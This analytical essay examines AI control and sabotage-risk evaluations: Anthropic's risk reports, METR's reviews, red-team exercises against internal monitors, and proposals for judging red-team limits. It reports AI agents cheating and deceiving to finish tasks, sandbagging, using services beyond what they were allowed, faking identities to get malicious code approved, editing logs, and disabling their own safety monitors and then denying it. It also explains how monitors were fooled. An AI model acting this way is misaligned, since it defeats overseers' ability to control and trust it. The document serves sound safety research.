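Anthropic (2025) wrote its first risk report as a pilot, before its own rules required one. It claimed that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, which is a claim about its inclinations rather than its abilities.

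Three tests supported the claim about hiding. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task in its written reasoning, which made it easier to catch than an older model, Sonnet 3.7. In the second test, Opus 4 had to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and it generally either did so obviously enough to be caught or did adequate work. In the third, Redwood's *Subversion Strategy Eval*, a model has to attack rarely enough to avoid spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the versions most like real use, but was somewhat competent when it could easily tell monitored work from unmonitored work.

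Anthropic added that it was not highly confident it had brought out the model's full ability on any of these tests, and that better prompting might noticeably improve the results. A small amount of fine-tuning on SHADE-Arena had not helped. The scores were therefore best estimates, and a red team that treated them as upper bounds could easily have been too weak.

The company still thought sandbagging very unlikely, because the tests monitored the model's reasoning. To fail on purpose, Opus 4 would have had to conclude that it was being tested and decide to think aloud about its side task, without writing down either thought.

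Red-teaming mostly supported the claim about goals. Investigators spent hundreds of hours interacting with the model and used more than a dozen kinds of test. In two earlier exercises, they had found misbehaviour that colleagues had planted in other models, known as model organisms. These exercises tested whether investigators could recognise a misaligned model, but not whether such a model could get past the company's monitors.

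### February 2026: little room to think in secret

By February, Anthropic could say much less about what its model couldn't do. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of research ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge that the model fell short of the next capability threshold. None of the 16 staff members surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The company described this as a "gray zone".

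The argument therefore relied more on what Opus 4.6 could do without being observed. Anthropic does not trust models to write down everything that influences them, since studies have found that models often leave out important, unflattering information. It claims only that a model can't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, because any unwritten reasoning must fit within single forward passes.

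Researchers checked whether Opus 4.6's written reasoning contained a hidden code by paraphrasing its reasoning about maths problems. The model did just as well with the paraphrase, so it was probably not relying on secret meanings in the exact wording. Meaningless filler, such as a repeated count, improved its performance slightly, which suggests that it can do some useful computation that its written reasoning doesn't show. But Anthropic thinks this works only for calculations that need very few sequential steps. It concluded that Opus 4.6 would struggle to keep working out a complicated plan in secret, or to pass one to its copies.

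Shlegeris assumes almost the opposite in his experiments, where the adversary plans extremely well and leaves no readable trace. Anthropic had evidence for its more optimistic view, but less than it wanted. It had adjusted its prompts for SHADE-Arena but had not fine-tuned the model for the task. On the *Subversion Strategy Eval*, it decided that it had brought out too little of the model's ability to rely on the results.

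Opus 4.6 completed the SHADE-Arena side task unnoticed 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That conclusion is reasonable for a model that attacks often, because its chance of succeeding unnoticed three times in a row is about 0.6% if the attempts are independent and all monitored. But a model that needs only one success has an 18% chance on its first attempt.

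Anthropic recognises that some forms of sabotage need only a few actions, but argues that those actions would be hard to carry out because the model would have to find an opportunity that mattered and exploit it without attracting attention. SHADE-Arena doesn't measure how well Opus 4.6 could do that inside Anthropic.

### April 2026: able to do the tasks, but not secretly

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used widely itself but released to only a small group of customers. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to do every task that the report's sabotage scenarios require, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic no longer argues from general incompetence, which was a large part of its case in October. It now relies on the model's inability to do these tasks secretly and reliably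 without practice.

The test results were mixed. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This figure counts only some of the runs, so it isn't comparable with the 18% from February. When researchers told the model to attempt only side tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed, it attempted only one and succeeded about 35% of the time, but the same prompt made it less successful on a similar private test. It also revealed a secret password in long conversations, as all recent Claude models do, and could not act at a chosen, very low rate under realistic conditions.

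Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6 but was worse at keeping the password and at controlling how often it acted. Anthropic calls this surprising and acknowledges that sandbagging could explain it, but thinks that unlikely because the model would have had to invent a believable pattern of failure without any sign of this in its reasoning. In a different test, however, Mythos Preview once deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious.

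Fine-tuning might answer the question. The obvious method would be to train the model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, but Anthropic expects that this would make the model unrealistically good at secrecy. It suggests instead training a secret, such as a hidden goal, into the model and checking whether the model reveals it during ordinary work. This would also make the test fairer, because the current tests put the secret in the prompt, and a secret the model has to read may be harder to keep than one trained into it.

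Without such a test, Anthropic has only "moderate confidence" that its monitors would detect most of the actions that sabotage would require. In October it had said outright that Opus 4 could not reliably hide the evidence of its actions.

### The red-teaming behind the April report

Anthropic's April report describes attacks on two monitoring systems, one for reinforcement learning and one for the model's everyday use inside the company.

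To test the training monitor, researchers collected known reward hacks, which are ways to earn a reward without properly doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. The researchers then asked Mythos Preview to disguise examples that the monitor had reliably caught. It never got an example below the threshold for a severe problem when it had one attempt at each, but it succeeded with about 40% of them when it could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds.

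Anthropic considers the second version "unrealistically adversarial" because the company doesn't train its models against this monitor, so they get no feedback to learn from. This is a sensible reason to limit the red team's attempts, but only if no feedback reaches the model by accident.

Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected this passage to say that the red-teaming had covered one key component of the training monitor, not the full system. Anthropic's system for monitoring everyday use, which the correction does not concern, shows why the distinction is important. Its first stage flags suspicious activity. A second stage discards about 95% of the flags and passes the most worrying cases to researchers. To test the second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise to a day's activity, and four reached a researcher.

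If the first stage catches 90% of attacks and the second passes on 80% of those, researchers see only 72%. A developer that tested just the first stage would think it was missing 10% of attacks when it was missing 28%. The 80% is very uncertain, because a result of four out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The second stage also failed in real use, after Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second did not pass them on.

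Testing a single component can also make a system look worse than it is, because other components may catch what that one misses. Only a test of the whole system can show which error is larger. In February, Anthropic said it had not evaluated its automatic monitors end to end, and in April it still had not done so with transcripts designed to evade them. Barrett and colleagues would call the narrower scope of these tests an undercutting defeater for any claim about the full system, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

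An outside attacker, a METR staff member, also spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring of everyday use. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. Anthropic says it already knew about more serious weaknesses than those this exercise found.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the weaknesses in the monitoring, reasoning that the model did not know about them and would get no feedback while looking for them. When researchers asked the model to guess the most important weaknesses, it did not name them. This is some evidence that it did not know them, but a scheming model that did would have good reason to hide it. A company that assumed a worst-case adversary would have had to conclude that the monitoring had failed.

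Anthropic acknowledges that it relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle. It removed details of the weaknesses from the public report partly to keep them out of future models' training data. It also says that its monitoring would be less effective against a model deliberately trained on instructions for evading it, though it thinks this is very unlikely to have happened.

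### How much the safeguards contribute

Anthropic divides the risk into pathways, such as stealing the model's weights or poisoning a later model's training data, and rates how much reassurance each of its arguments provides for each pathway. This table counts the ratings for the six pathways that appear in all three reports from October to April.

| Source of reassurance | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
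|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | 2 strong, 4 moderate | 2 strong, 4 moderate | 5 moderate, 1 weak |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | 1 strong, 3 moderate, 2 weak | 4 moderate, 2 weak | 2 moderate, 4 weak |

In every report, the claim that the model is unlikely to try is on average at least as strong as the claim about monitoring. Monitoring also provides less reassurance over time, even though Anthropic says it improved its monitoring between February and April. The counts are only a rough guide, because Anthropic sometimes divided its arguments differently and listed other sources of reassurance, such as ordinary computer security.

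Even the ratings for monitoring assume a limited adversary. In February, Anthropic explained that limits on the model's abilities often matter indirectly, because they give the company confidence that a simple monitor will be enough. If the model were better at hiding than Anthropic thought, the "moderate" ratings would no longer be justified.

One advantage of this approach over assuming the worst is that it uses what the company knows about its model. It also gives credit to safeguards that are easy to implement but would look worthless against a perfect adversary. Anthropic may well be right that none of these models was likely to cause a catastrophe. But each conclusion applies to only one model, and the company expects to redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the conclusion. Safeguards that had withstood a much stronger adversary could cover several generations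 of models.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR reviewed an unredacted version of the October report and had access to unpublished evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. Anthropic had revised its drafts in response to METR's comments, but the review still lists three significant issues and nine minor ones.

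One significant issue was Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought Anthropic should specify which tasks it meant, because hiding a bad goal may not be complex. A model could learn during training never to mention the goal, much as a person can avoid a subject out of habit. METR calls this kind of reasoning "instinctual". It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of it without this being obvious from any of Anthropic's tests.

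Recognising a test might be just as easy. If Opus 4 could do so without reasoning in writing, it could behave well throughout the alignment assessment and leave no written record of deciding to. METR therefore thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule this out. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged how hard some kinds of sabotage would be, which depends on the company's precautions.

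METR was also less impressed by the exercises with planted misbehaviour. The auditors had found behaviour that was broad, common and easy to trigger, which was weak evidence that they would find something rare or subtle. In a later exercise, described in Anthropic's April report, the alignment audit missed a model that introduced flaws into code only under particular conditions, although the company's monitoring detected it.

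Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be incompetent, since the company would then use it less. METR replied that a misaligned model might mislead researchers about long-term trends while waiting for a better opportunity.

These objections only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion. It still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. METR and Anthropic were therefore relying on much the same evidence.

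The review also uncovered a factual mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in February, when it wrote that its training did not directly encourage its models to make their reasoning look any particular way. In April it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the software that assigns rewards in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and that the error had also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Both mistakes made the written reasoning seem more trustworthy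 than the facts justified, and the claim that these models are bad at hiding things depends on that reasoning.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which was almost identical to the sabotage section of the February report. METR again agreed with the rating, but said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was again about models recognising tests, which might have made the alignment assessment less sensitive. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected it had missed more.

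METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use provides useful evidence about how a model behaves, but only after the company has decided to release it. Anthropic could not use this kind of evidence for Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. The company also gave less weight to its experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases.

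Instead of evidence from public use, Anthropic relied heavily on evidence from monitored work inside the company. It argues that test recognition doesn't affect this evidence, because the work is real. It admits that such work is less varied and adversarial than its tests, so it might not reveal how the model would behave in strange or extreme situations. To examine those, researchers reran the tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

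### "We would have seen it"

Anthropic's August 2026 report uses its claim about covert capabilities to support its claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. If a model had bad goals in most situations and could not hide them, people would probably have noticed, so the absence of clear signs is evidence that it has no such goals. That evidence would be much weaker if the model could hide its goals.

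The claim about covert ability also supports the report's claim about its safeguards. In its April report, Anthropic likewise used its tests of covert ability to estimate both whether the model would attack and whether an attack would succeed. An error in those tests would therefore weaken both estimates.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being badly misaligned and an independent 10% chance of having strong covert abilities (both figures are invented).

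| If the model is misaligned | Chance of passing the alignment assessment | Chance of then defeating the monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak covert abilities | 5% | 10% |
| Strong covert abilities | 90% | 70% |

If every aligned model passes the assessment, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 5% to about 0.7%. But two-thirds of the misaligned models that pass have strong covert abilities, which raises the average chance that a misaligned model that passes will defeat the monitors to 50%. The remaining risk is about 0.35%. A developer that used 16%, the average for all models before the assessment, would estimate the risk at 0.11%, about a third of the true figure.

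Anthropic has another reason to expect that it would notice an attacker. Even a poor monitor will probably catch a model that keeps attacking. A monitor that catches 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. The company could then look for similar attacks and restrict the model. This works when people can undo the damage and the model attacks more than once.

Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably attack more than once if it attacked at all. Suppose that a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with an independent probability p. Its chance of attacking exactly once is

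np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is highest when p = 1/n. For large n, that maximum is about 37%. Anthropic points out that the model is therefore more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice, however carefully it chooses its rate.

This is correct, but it doesn't establish that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. If a model with the best rate attacks at all, it stops at one attack about 58% of the time. At five times that rate, it would do so only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on its evidence that Mythos Preview can't control its rate so precisely. But that evidence comes from the test where Mythos Preview did surprisingly worse than Opus 4.6, and where Anthropic couldn't rule out sandbagging.

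### From "very low" to "low"

The August report raised Anthropic's risk rating from "very low" to "low". In the April report, Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably posed the greatest alignment risk. People gave the model harder work and supervised it less closely, and its rare failures could do more damage.

Anthropic warned that it would probably assign a higher risk to a much more capable model that behaved the same way. To keep the risk low, it would have to improve its safeguards faster than before. A risk rating can therefore rise because the company is less sure that misbehavior would be caught, even if the model's behavior is no worse.

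It is hard to say how large the change is, because the ratings are words rather than numerical ranges and Anthropic said in October that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. For comparison, Anthropic rated three of the four kinds of catastrophic risk in its February report, including sabotage, as "very low". It rated only the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", and added that this rating was substantially uncertain.

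### Similar arguments at other companies

Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm also relied on the model's limited ability. Anthropic's reports combine more kinds of evidence, including how the model behaves in use and how well the monitors perform, so they depend less on any one test. But both companies' arguments get weaker as their models become more capable.

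OpenAI claims that strong tests do not make its models turn against their developer, and Apollo Research will examine this claim. The claim is also about how the models behave, and it raises METR's question of whether the models can tell when someone is testing them.

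## What was learned when a human evaluator played the model?

Anthropic judged its models mostly by its own tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and draws on evidence that outsiders rarely see. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, and shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

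METR asked whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For example, an agent asked to run an experiment might also start copies of itself that keep working after the experiment ends. METR also asked how well such a deployment would withstand the company's security and monitoring. That depends on the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

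### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). These correspond roughly to the three factors in Balesni and colleagues' formula. A control evaluation assumes the model has a motive, but METR tried to find out whether the agents had one.

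The agents' abilities were uneven, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or looking for software flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which made no money in four attempts when it was given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much as it could.

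To judge motive, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. When tasks were hard, agents routinely cheated or deceived people to finish, or to look as though they had. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one very hard programming task. In another case, it was told to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left, so it found a free model online and used that instead. 80,000 Hours thinks a shortage of computing power is currently the main reason an agent might start a rogue deployment. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

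To assess opportunity, METR relied on what the companies told it about their monitoring and, at Anthropic, on an exercise in which a person played the model.

### Three weeks as a misaligned model

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. He had to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise separately from METR's wider assessment, and Anthropic described it in its April report.

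Rein examined only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several previously unknown weaknesses and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic has been fixing these weaknesses, in one case within a day.

Rein was more optimistic about catching a misaligned model eventually. Anthropic couldn't count on noticing any particular rogue action, but a model would need to take many such actions to achieve anything important, and he estimated that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most. By then the model might have planted some flaws to make later sabotage easier, but Anthropic would probably find and undo most of them.

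### From a person's success to a model's

To judge whether a model could have done what Rein did, METR measured how far the models fell short of him.

Rein's success showed that the monitoring would not stop an attacker who knew as much as he did and planned as well. METR then needed to know whether a model could find such a plan, carry it out and keep it secret.

Rein compiled 16 effective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring and 16 ineffective ones. The company's best internal models scored near chance at telling the two groups apart. Models were also very bad at using one of his most effective methods, even when he helped them. When agents tried to hide sabotage, they made obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications.

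The biggest difference between Rein and the models was probably that he could think in private, while the companies' most capable models can't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR judged that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming. It concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

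METR thought agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at any of the four companies. But it didn't think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

A small deployment is much easier because fewer things have to go right. This table shows an attacker's chance of completing a short attack and a long one if every step has the same chance of success. The numbers are invented.

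| Chance of getting each step right | Completes 5 steps (starting a deployment) | Completes 50 steps (making it last) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

If the model is in the top row and the person playing it is in the bottom row, both can usually start a deployment. But a developer that used the person's success rate to estimate the model's would overestimate the chance of a lasting deployment almost eightfold.

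### Was the discount justified?

METR had evidence about the abilities Rein's attacks required, which gave it better grounds for discounting his success than a general belief that models are less capable than people. Some of that evidence was thin, though.

The test had only 32 strategies, so a model that classified 16 correctly could have a true accuracy from about 32% to 68%. It also measured how well models judged Rein's ideas, not how good their own ideas were. A model that chose at random from his list would pick an effective strategy half the time. If only one in 20 of the model's own ideas would work, choosing among them at random would succeed 5% of the time. Choosing from those it classified as effective, with 68% accuracy, would raise that only to about 10%. So the discount depends more on the quality of the model's ideas than on its exact score.

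A scheming model could also have sandbagged by answering at random, though METR could read its raw reasoning and might have noticed.

The argument about Rein's notes is stronger, but it assumes that the model's written reasoning reveals its plans. METR tested how misleading such reasoning could be, and the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. Anthropic's error with Mythos Preview showed that such training can still happen unintentionally.

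A monitor also has to read the plan before the model carries it out, because a successful attacker could disable the monitor, as Rein showed. METR and Redwood Research later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a monitor catches 95% of the plans it reads, and a plan is equally likely to appear anywhere in the traffic, the company would catch 89% of plans at the higher coverage and 71% at the lower. In both cases, most of the missed plans would be in traffic that no monitor read.

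Rein also knew things that the models may not have known. He thought models could exploit many of the weaknesses fairly easily if they had the right facts. A model could learn those facts without getting better at planning, so ignorance is a less reliable reason than inability for assuming a weaker adversary.

METR's conclusion still seems sound for the models of early 2026. A lasting rogue deployment would have required planning, stealth and reliable execution, and the evidence suggested that the models were weak at all three. But treating the models as less capable than the human evaluator wouldn't justify leaving a vulnerability open if it was easy to fix. That assumption is more useful when a developer has to decide whether to stop using a model during a repair that takes a lot of work.

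Readers have to take some of the evidence on trust. Companies could leave the pilot without public notice, and they could redact their unpublished information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls.

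However, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR's reviewers had less independence when they assessed Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's document, and Anthropic could veto publication.

### How long the discount could last

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" if alignment, security and monitoring did not get stronger, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. Better safeguards could therefore offset some of the models' new abilities.

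The invented table shows how quickly a discount like this could shrink. If an agent's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 97.5%, it becomes more than three times as likely to complete 50 steps. A developer that tested only single steps might barely notice the improvement.

Progress also seems to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A discount that would have lasted 12 months at the old rate would last six months at double the rate, or four to nine months across METR's range.

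METR claimed that agents couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed the limit of that reassurance, which is that someone has to notice a problem before an investigation can begin. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that each of the incidents known by early August took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or even months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched them itself, and they left plenty of evidence for investigators to find.

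Rein's estimate that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model within days or weeks covered everyday work that the company monitors. The summer's incidents happened during tests of cyber abilities, and OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. So the delays in catching them don't prove him wrong, but a developer can't apply his estimate to work it monitors less closely.

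One of those incidents also suggests that agents were getting better at deception. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone else spotted the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. METR had found in the spring that agents were weak at stealth and at understanding their opponents. This agent still failed to stay hidden, but it tried to influence what several people believed about it.

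In October, two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app, and took this as permission to switch off security alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, a model may not need Rein's strategic judgement to disable a monitor if it can do so during its normal work.

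Until then, there was still some reason to assume a weaker adversary. In the same month, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, since agents had left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in logs. But people know about these incidents because they found such evidence, so the incidents can't show how often agents hide misbehaviour successfully.

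### The exercises that followed

METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI expanded it while they were there.

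CNA reports that the exercise aimed to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could "in principle" disable or get around the monitoring. Estimating the actual risk would also require measuring how far OpenAI's models fall short of a human attacker, as METR did for Anthropic's. Outsiders have limited means of checking such an estimate. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

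METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026. In late November, its list of updates included the OpenAI exercise and two reviews of Anthropic's August report, but no second Frontier Risk Report. This is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published one, because the list also omits the first report. The first report's conclusion applies to the models that companies were using in February and March, before Sol and Astra.

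## Who sets the red team's limits, and when are they revised?

METR had to judge how far the models of early 2026 fell short of a human attacker, and someone has to repeat that judgement for each new model. In a control evaluation, neither team should make it alone. The blue team finishes sooner if it can dismiss an attack as unfair, and it can almost always point to something the red team knew that the model might not. The red team wins more often with every extra affordance, and it can always find a reason to ask for another because nobody can prove that a model has no hidden abilities.

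### A dispute over one affordance

Balesni and colleagues propose a four-step process in which a judge decides the red team's limits, though they say it has not yet been extensively tested in practice. Suppose a company uses a monitor to flag some of its coding assistant's changes for human review, and will accept an attack success rate of up to 5%.

First, the red team lists the safety properties it thinks the assistant could violate, and proposes an attack and a test for the most important one. Here, the property is that no harmful flaw gets into the company's software unnoticed. The red team wants its adversary to study the reviewers' past decisions and learn what they tend to miss.

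The blue team can then challenge the proposal. In this example, it objects that the assistant can't open the database where the company keeps those decisions. The judge decides whether a violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the test is a good way to detect one, and whether the attack is fair. If any answer is no, the red team has to make a new proposal. The judge agrees with the blue team about the database but finds that reviewers also leave comments in the code, which the assistant reads every day. The red team revises its proposal to use only the comments, and the judge accepts it.

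The red team then runs the test. Its attacks succeed 24 times out of 400 (6%), so the judge rules that the safeguards are insufficient.

Finally, the blue team has to improve the safeguards, so it moves the comments to a system that the assistant can't reach. In the next round, 8 of 400 attacks (2%) succeed, and the judge moves on to the red team's next idea.

The argument was useful because it made people find out what the assistant could read. If the judge had believed the blue team, the company would have measured a 2% success rate while the real assistant could still read the comments. If the red team had received the whole database, moving the comments would have made no difference to the test, and the company might have hired more reviewers instead.

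In one example, Balesni and colleagues imagine a judge who twice refuses attacks that depend on technical access to a detector, because other safeguards should stop the model from getting that access. The judge then lets the red team see the detector's verdicts and learn from them. A deployed model couldn't learn from its errors this way, but the judge considers the advantage a reasonable safety margin. The two refusals are justified only while the other safeguards work. Soto recommends checking whether the remaining safeguards would be enough if one failed.

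A judge will also make mistakes. One who refuses 5% of fair attacks has a 64% chance of refusing at least one of 20 fair attacks, which would then go untested. If a refused attack is easy to run, the red team could run it anyway and report the result separately. If it fails, the teams no longer need to argue about whether it was fair. But the judge should rule before seeing the result, because a company in a hurry to release its model will be more tempted to call an attack unfair once it has succeeded.

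### The green team

Soto would give these decisions to an impartial "green team" that also consults outside experts. The judge in the other proposal mostly responds to what the red and blue teams bring up, so if both overlook the comments in the code, the issue may never come up. A green team could list everything the assistant can read before the first attack. It would also settle questions about the whole exercise, such as which models the red team may control and how closely the test environment should match the real one. It might miss objections that a rival team would have raised, so the red and blue teams should both be able to challenge its decisions.

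Soto worries about the time this takes. He thinks developers' scarcest resources are researchers' hours and serial time, which is the time that passes while one step waits for another. If 20 disputes take three working days each, one after another, they delay the model by 12 weeks. If a green team could settle 15 of them in a two-week review beforehand, the remaining five would take another three weeks, for a total of five weeks.

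He also wants developers to move as much of the red team's work as possible outside the company, and to fit control evaluations into their other standard practices. He said the UK's AI Security Institute was working on guidelines for a process that would be robust and efficient. Outside red teams save researchers time, but somebody at the company still has to explain the system to them.

### Pay, stock and secrecy

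Balesni and colleagues point out that red team members who want the model released quickly have a reason not to look too hard for flaws. They suggest tying part of the team's pay to the flaws it finds, with larger rewards for more serious ones. They also suggest that its members might hold no stock options in the company, and that the team could include outsiders, such as people from government safety institutes.

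The reward has to exceed what a delay would cost the red team's members. Someone with $2 million of stock who expects a delayed release to lower the stock's price by 1% would expect to lose $20,000 by reporting a serious flaw, so a $5,000 bonus wouldn't be enough. Rewards also give the red team a reason to ask for more affordances, since these make flaws easier to find. A developer could pay only for attacks that the judge accepts as fair, though this would make the judge's decisions even more contentious.

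Balesni and colleagues suggest paying the blue team more if it needs fewer rounds to defeat the red team. This encourages it to build safeguards that last, but also to object to attacks that might lead to another round. They also suggest giving the team's members stock, so that members care about the company's long-term interests, or tying their bonuses to the number and severity of incidents over several years of deployment. The bonus is a better remedy for unfair objections, because a blue team that talked the judge out of a fair attack could lose money if the model later used that attack. But an attack that nobody notices doesn't reduce anyone's bonus, and people who would lose money by reporting an incident may keep quiet.

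These incentives apply to the two teams but not to the judge, who may own company stock and report to a manager who wants to release the model. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had a group of company leaders recommend safeguards, which senior leadership could approve or reject. If the judge could likewise only make recommendations, the company could release the model even after the judge ruled an attack fair.

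A blue team that knows every detail of the successful attacks may block those attacks and little else. In another example from Balesni and colleagues, a judge notices this pattern after two rounds of repairs and gives the blue team a month to find a defence against the whole class of attacks. If the team fails, it must make a safety case that doesn't rely on that safeguard.

Keeping the attacks secret from the blue team would help, but then it couldn't argue about whether they were fair. The teams could argue about affordances instead. The blue team in the invented dispute could object to the use of the reviewers' comments without knowing what the red team planned to do with them. After a successful attack, the judge could tell the blue team what kind of harm got through and which safeguards missed it, but keep the method secret until the blue team had finished its repairs.

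### When to reopen a ruling

Balesni and colleagues let the red team keep making proposals after deployment. The judge decides whether a new one is serious enough to pause or restrict the model immediately, or whether to run a test first. But the red team might not hear about a change that makes an old ruling wrong, so each ruling should come with a list of events that would reopen it. For the ruling that the assistant couldn't read the reviewers' decisions, the list might look like this:

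| Event | Why the ruling might now be wrong |
|---|---|
| New model | The company trained it on old code that still contained the comments |
| New tools or access | A new search tool can open the review database |
| New capability result | Tests show that the model can predict what reviewers will miss without seeing their decisions |
| Incident | An agent elsewhere in the company obtains records that staff thought were out of reach |
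| Lapse in a safeguard | Reviewers start leaving comments in the code again |

Soto is particularly concerned about lapses because he expects a misaligned model to notice them quickly and exploit them. An employee who is too lazy to follow part of the procedure could give the model an advantage that the judge had denied the red team.

OpenAI already recognises some of these triggers for red-teaming in general. In its contribution to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it wrote that it "may" repeat red-team assessments periodically, after changes to infrastructure or code, or in response to threats, wording that does not commit it to doing so.

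Periodic reviews are useful because people forget to report changes. If there is a 3% chance each week that someone changes the assistant's access without telling the judge, the chance of at least one unreported change within six months is about 55%. Rulings should therefore expire even if nothing seems to have changed.

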